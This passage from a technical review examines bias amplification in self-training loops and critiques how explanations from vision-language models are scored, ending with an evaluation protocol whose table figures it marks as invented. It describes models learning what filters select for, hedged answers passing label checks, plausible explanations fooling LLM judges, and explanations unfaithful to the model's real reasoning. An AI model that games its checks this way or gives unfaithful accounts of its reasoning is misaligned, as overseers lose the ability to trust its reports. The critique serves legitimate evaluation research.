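Roe and colleagues also cite *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that training on a model's own output strengthens its preference for its own writing, but that study did not retrain any models. Models such as GPT-4 translated a sentence, criticised the translation and revised it, and the software accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher. The study defined *self-bias* as the average difference between the model's score and a human's.

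On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its translations from Yoruba by 8.1 points at first and by 14.6 after ten revisions. One person rated 50 examples at each stage and found no measurable improvement in quality. The overrating could have grown without the model becoming more biased, because a rule that accepts whatever scores higher also accepts translations that the model merely overrates, and these accumulate with every revision.

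Self-bias also grows when a model picks its favourite from many answers. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points, but its favourite out of 32 by 20.9. Xu and colleagues expect training on such favourites to increase self-bias further, but they did not test this. Their result is relevant to any loop in which the model helps choose its training data. The experiments by Roe and colleagues did not include this kind of selection.

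### Biases that the model already had

Whether a trait is new to the model may matter as much as the training method. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares repeated self-training to the way a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the underlying theory, in which a chain of learners who all start with the same expectations eventually drifts towards them, whatever the first data looked like. The theory assumes the learners follow the rules of probability, which real models do only approximately.

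If the theory holds, an implanted trait should fade when each round restarts from an original model that lacks it, and a bias the original model already has should return or grow. Hopelessness was an implanted trait, and the original models scored only 2 to 5 on it. GPT-2 already leaned to the centre and right before any fine-tuning. The theory can't fully explain GPT-2's later shift, though, because the right-leaning share rose far beyond the original 46.8%.

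In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) later examined an existing bias, with and without restarts. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small text model, on short professional biographies for five rounds. The model either completed biographies from human-written openings or wrote whole ones after reading three examples. The table shows a bias score based on how differently the model recognises men's and women's professions, where zero means no difference.

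| Text generation and starting weights | Before self-training | Rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human openings, continuing | 13.2 | 15.8, 15.4, 15.9, 20.4, 19.4 |
| Human openings, restarting | 13.2 | 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3, 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, continuing | 13.2 | 16.4, 18.8, 15.6, 13.9, 13.5 |
| Whole biographies, restarting | 13.2 | 16.4, 16.4, 18.2, 19.7, 18.9 |

Bias rose in the first round in all four cases, so restarting did not prevent it. With human openings, the restarted model's bias then fluctuated without a clear trend, much like the persistent traits in the other experiments. Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that continuing makes the problem worse holds only with human openings. With whole biographies, the continued model's bias fell back after the second round, but by then the model was getting worse in general. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four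 options per question, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about the level of guessing. Its accuracy in choosing the right one of two professions fell from 80% to 72%. Two other tests still showed more gender bias than before self-training, so the lower bias score does not mean that the model had become fairer.

Restarting doesn't stop every other kind of drift either. Guo and colleagues restarted two 7-billion-parameter text models in each of ten rounds and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose for three rounds and then fell well below its starting level. Keeping the 70% of texts that a larger model scored as most useful prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% did not.

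### Applying the results to models that interpret images

The experiments by Roe and colleagues used single questions, no images and mostly small datasets. They also had no filter, which is probably the largest difference from the multimodal loops. Without a filter, an answer with the trait is as likely to enter the training data as any other, so nothing favours the trait. SelfSynthX continues training from earlier weights, which may matter little in ordinary fine-tuning. But it also selects answers, so a habit can spread, as the mentions of birdsong did in the earlier example.

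Filtering by label match, for example, favours hedging. "A blue grosbeak or an indigo bunting" passes if either guess is right, because the answer contains the correct label. Suppose 5% of a model's answers name two species, and 90% of these pass, compared with 60% of the answers that name one. If the model reproduces the mix of answers it is trained on, two-species answers make up 21% of its output after four rounds. If imperfect copying reduced their odds by a tenth each round, their share would still reach 15%. Accuracy would also appear to improve if the test only checked whether the answer contained the label.

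OSCAR is closer to the set-up in which traits grew reliably, because it uses DPO and builds on the previous round's model. But it ranks answers by accuracy and quality, not by resemblance to the newest model. It also had the side effect of making the model name fewer real objects, but this effect did not keep growing after the first round.

A trait can also start to grow without a filter, as the rising share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures suggests. Accuracy scores like those for SelfSynthX and R3V would not reveal a growing tendency to flatter. To test for this directly, researchers could show the model photographs, have the user confidently suggest the wrong species, and count how often the model agrees after each round of retraining.

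## How the quality of explanations is checked

Researchers can measure flattery just by counting answers. An explanation such as "the chestnut wing bars show that this is a blue grosbeak" is harder to check because it can fail in several ways, each of which needs a separate check. For example, the bars may be hidden in this photograph, or the model may have identified the bird by its bill and mentioned the bars only because descriptions of the species usually include them.

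| Question | Evidence needed | A poor explanation that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an explanation? | The text of the answer | "A seagull, because it is flying over the ocean" |
| Does it fit the species? | A list of typical features | One that cites wing bars hidden in this photograph |
| Is it grounded? | The photograph, or annotations of it | One that cites a visible bill that had no influence on the answer |
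| Is it faithful? | The model's answers to altered photographs | One that cites the background, which really did decide the answer |
| Does it help? | The decisions of whoever reads it | One that gives away the right answer with a false reason |

### Scores for the SelfSynthX explanations

Shi and colleagues used three scores. For *explanation existence*, GPT-4o decides whether an answer contains a valid explanation. For the *cognition score*, GPT-4o receives the explanation and the species' label-level concepts, and rates from 0 to 1 how well they fit together. Perplexity stands for fluency. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

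$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token.

The explanation existence score mainly identifies models that have stopped giving explanations. It was between 0.92 and 1.00 before fine-tuning, 0 after training on labels alone, and 1.00 after training on either kind of explanation. Perplexity got worse, rising from 4.28 to 6.53 on CUB-200. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the specialised content of the new explanations, which is plausible. But perplexity measures predictability rather than truth, so a stock phrase that is false for the bird pictured can score better than an unusual one that is true.

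The cognition score is the main evidence for the quality of the explanations. The main results include one value per method, and the appendix adds the values for each round of SelfSynthX.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | General explanations | Training without the filter | SelfSynthX, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.78, 0.82 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.83, 0.86 |
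| FGVC-Aircraft | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78, 0.79 |
| PLD | – | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86 |
| HAM10000 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.77, 0.84, 0.83, 0.87 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.24 | 0.79 | – | 0.67, 0.80, 0.81, 0.87 |

SelfSynthX's final score was higher than its score after the first round on every dataset, although the gain on the aircraft dataset was only 0.01. This is not good evidence against drift, because the score does not measure whether the explanations are true of the photographs.

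### What the cognition score misses

GPT-4o assigns the cognition score from a prompt that contains no image. Under the prompt's instructions, an explanation need not cover all the concepts, and it gets the top score of 1 if it contains nothing irrelevant to them. An explanation that cites a single typical feature can therefore get a 1 even if the photograph doesn't show that feature.

One published answer identifies a rusty blackbird by its slender black bill and rusty tones, and adds that the species often gathers in large flocks and lives in wetlands. These habits are typical of the species, but a portrait of one bird can't show what the species often does. GPT-4o might mark the answer down for mentioning them if its list contained only physical features, but the lists also include some habits, such as the stiff-winged gliding of the sooty albatross.

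The rusty tones are harder to check because, according to the answer, they appear mainly outside the breeding season and so may be absent from a photograph taken in spring. They would still fit any reasonable list of the species' features, and the explanation would get the same score whether the bird in the photograph was rusty or black.

General statements of this kind are common in the published examples. Seven of the eight bird answers from trained models mention song, range, habitat or habits. The eighth describes a northern cardinal's red plumage, crest and black mask. It answers a question about which features led to the conclusion, so the question's wording may explain some of the difference.

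Shi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to their selection of image-level concepts, which they say keeps features absent from the photograph out of the training data. It may well do so, but a judge without the photograph can't confirm it.

The cognition score also leaves out wrong answers. On HAM10000, the model trained on general explanations named 8.45% of the skin lesions correctly, yet it scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for SelfSynthX. The first score is based on about 423 images and the second on about 4,260. If each wrong answer counted as zero, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.74.

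On CUB-200, explanations are scored only when the model names the bird correctly. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 did so for only about 156 of the 5,794 test photographs, so the scores of 0.67 before fine-tuning and 0.82 after it are for explanations of very different sets of photographs. Scoring only correct answers also leaves out the explanations most likely to mislead, those that make a wrong name sound convincing.

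Another weakness is that the filter and the score both depend on GPT-4o's list of concepts. The score was 0.71 without the filter and 0.82 with it, which shows that the model learned what the filter selects for. If the list wrongly gives a species white-tipped wings, an explanation that repeats the mistake can be favored by the filter and also score higher. Scoring explanations against a list from a field guide would make the score more independent of the filter.

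To their credit, Shi and colleagues also published heatmaps, which do use the photographs. Software calculates how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and marks the most influential areas. The examples show dogs, aircraft and chest X-rays, each with one map for the model trained only on labels and one for SelfSynthX. The team concludes that training on explanations can keep a model from relying on accidental features.

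The heatmaps are the study's only evidence about what influenced the answers, and they don't depend on the concept list. But the examples are selected, and the study doesn't count how often the maps look better. A heatmap also shows where the influential pixels are without showing what the model takes from them, so a bright patch over a bird's head could reflect the shape of the bill, the colour of the feathers or the position of the eye.

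### Comparing explanations with the photograph

Grounding can be measured directly when people have already recorded what each photograph shows. *WISE* measures it with the concept labels that come with CUB-200 and seven other datasets. Its *interpretability* score is the share of statements in an explanation that agree with the labels for that image. Statements about absent features count too, so "no crest" is correct if the crest is labelled as absent.

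Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 55.2% on CUB-200 when prompted to reason step by step. After training with WISE, it scored 65.0%. The average over all eight datasets rose from 50.8% to 87.8%. The paper calls this an improvement of 37%, but it is 37 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because GPT-4o evaluated the untrained model's free text, while simple text matching was used for the trained model's fixed phrases.

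In the bird results, 38% of the features the model claimed were present disagreed with the labels, even after WISE had trained it on individual concepts. A cognition score of 0.82 for fitting the species could therefore accompany many false statements about individual birds. No one seems to have applied the WISE measure to SelfSynthX, although both used CUB-200.

*WISE* normally leaves features that are hard to see out of the training data, even when they are present in the image. In an experiment without this step, the share of correct statements on CUB-200 fell from 65.0% to 32.7%. The model apparently learned to guess when its training data mentioned details it couldn't make out. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have done the same in the OSCAR experiments after training on a stronger model's descriptions.

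A model could score highly on this measure by mentioning only one obvious feature, so the number of features also matters. WISE explanations for birds use seven concepts on average.

Most pictures have no such labels. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses multimodal models as judges. The method first separates the steps of a reasoning text that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions. The judges then check each descriptive step against the image, and people review the judges' work. In the earlier example of the ice cream chart, the step "Monday's bar reaches 36" would fail even though the final answer of 14 is correct.

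Uppaal and colleagues measure grounding as the term is used here, though they call it visual *faithfulness*. They also had models find and rewrite their own faulty descriptive steps. The share of such steps fell while accuracy on the final answers held up, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

### How far to trust a multimodal judge

Giving the judge the photograph helps only if the judge uses it well. Lin and colleagues tested several models on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o, which judged the SelfSynthX explanations, picked the better answer in 67.6% of the pairs about hallucination, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 55.0%. Much better models now exist, but these figures are relevant to results that depend on GPT-4o.

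Newer research suggests that explanations are especially hard to judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) keeps the image, the question and a wrong answer the same, and adds an explanation that supports the answer. Across 14 judges from five model families, plausible explanations made the judges more likely to accept wrong answers. In one example, the verdict changed from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The effect also appeared with other kinds of tasks, sources of explanations and rating scales.

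In self-training, a filter may favour answers that sound like good explanations. If later rounds produce more polished text, a judge may miss more of its errors, and the model would seem to improve even if its explanations were no more accurate.

Images can mislead judges too. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tests judges that are supposed to assess a text and ignore the accompanying picture, and reports that irrelevant context makes their verdicts less stable. Giving a judge more material therefore does not always make it more reliable.

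One remedy is to give the judge a written statement of what the picture shows, so that it only has to compare texts. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) used such a judge. One of the study's authors checked 719 of its decisions and accepted 718, but had seen each verdict first, which makes agreement easier. A second version of the judge, which wasn't told what kind of text had accompanied the picture, scored only 90.2% in a separate check of 1,799 cases, and 85.7% when the accompanying text was false.

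A judge should also stay the same throughout an experiment. Lin and colleagues started from a Llama model with 11 billion parameters and trained it as a judge on its own verdicts for four rounds. Its accuracy on the hallucination pairs was 30.4% before training and 36.2%, 52.9%, 42.6% and 51.4% after successive rounds. If someone had used the newest version to grade another model after each round, these swings could have been mistaken for changes in that model.

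Correct verdicts don't guarantee sound reasons. In one case, Lin and colleagues' judge chose the right answer for its style and missed a transcription error in the text. They also compared reasoning from early and late rounds in 20 examples, without telling the evaluator which round each came from. The later reasoning was better in 11 examples and the earlier in two. This result is encouraging, and hiding the round is good practice, but 20 examples are too few to show whether particular errors became more common.

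Kaya and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, audit the answers used for training. They kept its verdicts from the model being trained, so that model could not learn to produce answers the auditor would accept. The auditor found 12% of SIMIT's answers to be wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for methods that rely on self-agreement or self-judgment.

The audit also showed where the errors were. If $L$ stands for a wrong training answer and $M$ for a question that the original model got wrong, the measure is

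$$\delta = P(L \mid M) - P(L \mid \text{not } M).$$

$\delta$ was −6.5 percentage points for SIMIT and ranged from +22 to +79 for the other methods, so the other methods' bad training answers were concentrated on the questions the model most needed to learn. The same calculation would be useful for false features in explanations, but it requires examining photographs the model gets wrong, which the cognition score leaves out.

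### Removing a feature and asking again

An explanation can be true of the photograph and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. To find out, researchers change the feature it cites. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes a procedure with four stages:

1. The model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer.
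2. A language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes those features.
4. The model answers and explains again, and a score records how well its responses fit the change.

If the editor paints over the grosbeak's chestnut wing bars and the model's answer changes to "indigo bunting, because the wings are plain", the bars evidently mattered. If the answer is still "blue grosbeak" and the explanation still cites the bars, the model generated that explanation without relying on the picture. The result is ambiguous if the answer is still "blue grosbeak" but the explanation cites the thick bill, because the bars may have contributed to the first answer even though the bill was enough without them.

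Under the scoring instructions in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a response gets 5 points if both the answer and the explanation fit the edited picture, and 3 if the new answer is correct but the explanation is only generic. The instructions also cover responses that give the correct new answer but still cite the removed feature.

This scale only partly measures grounding. A model could recognise a bird by its overall shape and then describe whatever features were visible. After each edit, it would write a new, accurate description and get full marks, even though none of the features it named had influenced its answer.

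A more direct measure uses the probabilities of the possible answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object and tests whether explanations are more likely to mention it when its removal changes those probabilities a lot. This change can be measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1.

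For example, suppose that removing the wing bars has an effect of 0.5, the bill 0.3, and the tail and the branch 0.1 each. An explanation that mentions the bars and the bill has a correlation of 0.90 with these effects, while one that mentions the bars and the tail has a correlation of only 0.30. A real test would calculate the correlation over many pictures.

In eight open models, explanations written after the answer tracked these effects more consistently than reasoning written before it. This is surprising, because only reasoning that comes first can influence the answer. The result is somewhat encouraging for SelfSynthX, whose answers about birds name the species before explaining the choice. But the study removed whole objects, and a model may be worse at reporting the influence of a detail as small as a wing bar.

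The same study warns that image editors can leave traces. If the answer changes after an edit, the cause may be a smudge on the wing rather than the missing wing bars. A second edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture would give some idea of how much the editing itself affects the answer.

Experimenters can also alter the reasoning instead of the picture. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) examines models trained through reinforcement learning to include visual information in their written reasoning. Corrupting the visual parts left the answers nearly unchanged, while changing the text affected them significantly. The models thus relied little on the visual evidence in their reasoning, which was often inaccurate even when the answer was correct.

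The study attributes the problem to the reward, which required the models to mix visual and written information but didn't check whether the visual information was right. SelfSynthX doesn't train on this kind of reasoning, but it could have a similar problem because its filter compares an answer with a list of features without testing whether those features affect the name.

### Whether an explanation helps

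An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests usefulness on a weaker model. Its text-only system decides whether a document supports a claim and explains its verdict. During training, the system is rewarded for an explanation if a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, not trained for this task, reaches the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.

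Without this reward, the average rating of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 84.7, while the verdict score fell only from 86.4 to 85.7. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, again only where the verdict was correct. People also compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, and rated the rest as ties. They found GPT-4o's more readable slightly more often, in 23% of cases against 15%.

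This reward is weak because an explanation can help the weaker model by giving away the verdict. "The document never mentions this" leads that model to the right answer whenever the claim is unsupported, even if the explanation is false because the document mentions the subject and contradicts the claim. For birds, the species name would have to be removed from the explanation before the weaker model sees it.

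Even then, a description copied from a field guide would help the weaker model. Researchers could test whether an explanation is specific to the photograph by swapping it for one written about another photograph of the same species. If the weaker model does equally well with the replacement, the original was probably only a general description of the species.

A weaker model is not always a good stand-in for a human reader. Shi and colleagues show conversations in which their model names a leaf disease, describes the symptoms and recommends a copper-based fungicide. They say that such details increase users' trust, but they did not test this with users. Trust alone would also be the wrong measure, because a good explanation should make people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The results with multimodal judges are a reason to measure both effects.

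### A protocol for four rounds

Shi and colleagues tracked the cognition score from round to round, but not whether the explanations stayed grounded or faithful. For SelfSynthX on CUB-200, tracking both would take five steps:

1. Fix the conditions. The experimenters choose 600 test photographs, three per species, and use the same photographs, question and judge throughout. They save the model after every round. A control run starts from the model after round 1 and trains for equally long, but only on the first round's answers.
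2. Split the explanations into single statements. Statements that no photograph could confirm, such as those about song, go into a separate count. Explanations of wrong names stay in the test.
3. Check grounding. A judge compares each remaining statement with the labels for that photograph, without access to the species name or the rest of the explanation, which might sway it. For each version of the model, two people then look at the photographs and check 200 statements that the judge rejected and 200 that it accepted. They know neither the round nor the verdict.
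4. Check faithfulness. In 100 photographs, an editor removes a feature that the explanation cites. In a second copy, it alters a patch of the same size elsewhere. The effect of the feature is the additional fall in the probability of the original species name.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, most cases of growing traits did not recur when the random choices changed.

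The human check matters because the judge's errors may change along with the model. Suppose the judge rejects 24% of the statements in both the first and the fourth round. In the first round, people find that 133 of the 200 rejected statements are really false, as are 11 of the 200 accepted ones. The estimated share of false statements is

$$0.24 \times \frac{133}{200} + 0.76 \times \frac{11}{200} \approx 0.20.$$

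In the fourth round, the counts are 140 and 29, and the estimate is 0.28. The model has become less accurate about what it sees, but the judge's figures have not changed. The judge now misses more errors, perhaps because the model has learned vaguer phrases that are easier to match with a label.

The full results might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Control at the end |
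|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct species names, % | 80 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 83 |
| Statements the judge rejects, % | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| False statements after the human check, % | 20 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 21 |
| Effect of removing a cited feature, percentage points | 16 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 15 |

The eight-point rise in false statements has a margin of error of about five points if the statements are independent. The true margin would be somewhat larger, because several statements often come from the same explanation. False statements rose by only one point in the control run, which suggests that the answers added in later rounds caused the rise, rather than the longer training. The smaller effect of removing features would mean that the explanations had also become less faithful, but with only 100 photographs this could be noise.

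The human check would cover 2,000 statements for the five versions of the model. At half a minute per statement, each person would need about 17 hours for one training run. If that is too much work, a developer could check only the first and last rounds and the control.

If false statements became equally common in the control run, the later answers would not be the cause. The first round's answers would be the more likely source, and the developer should correct the image-level concepts before changing the filter.
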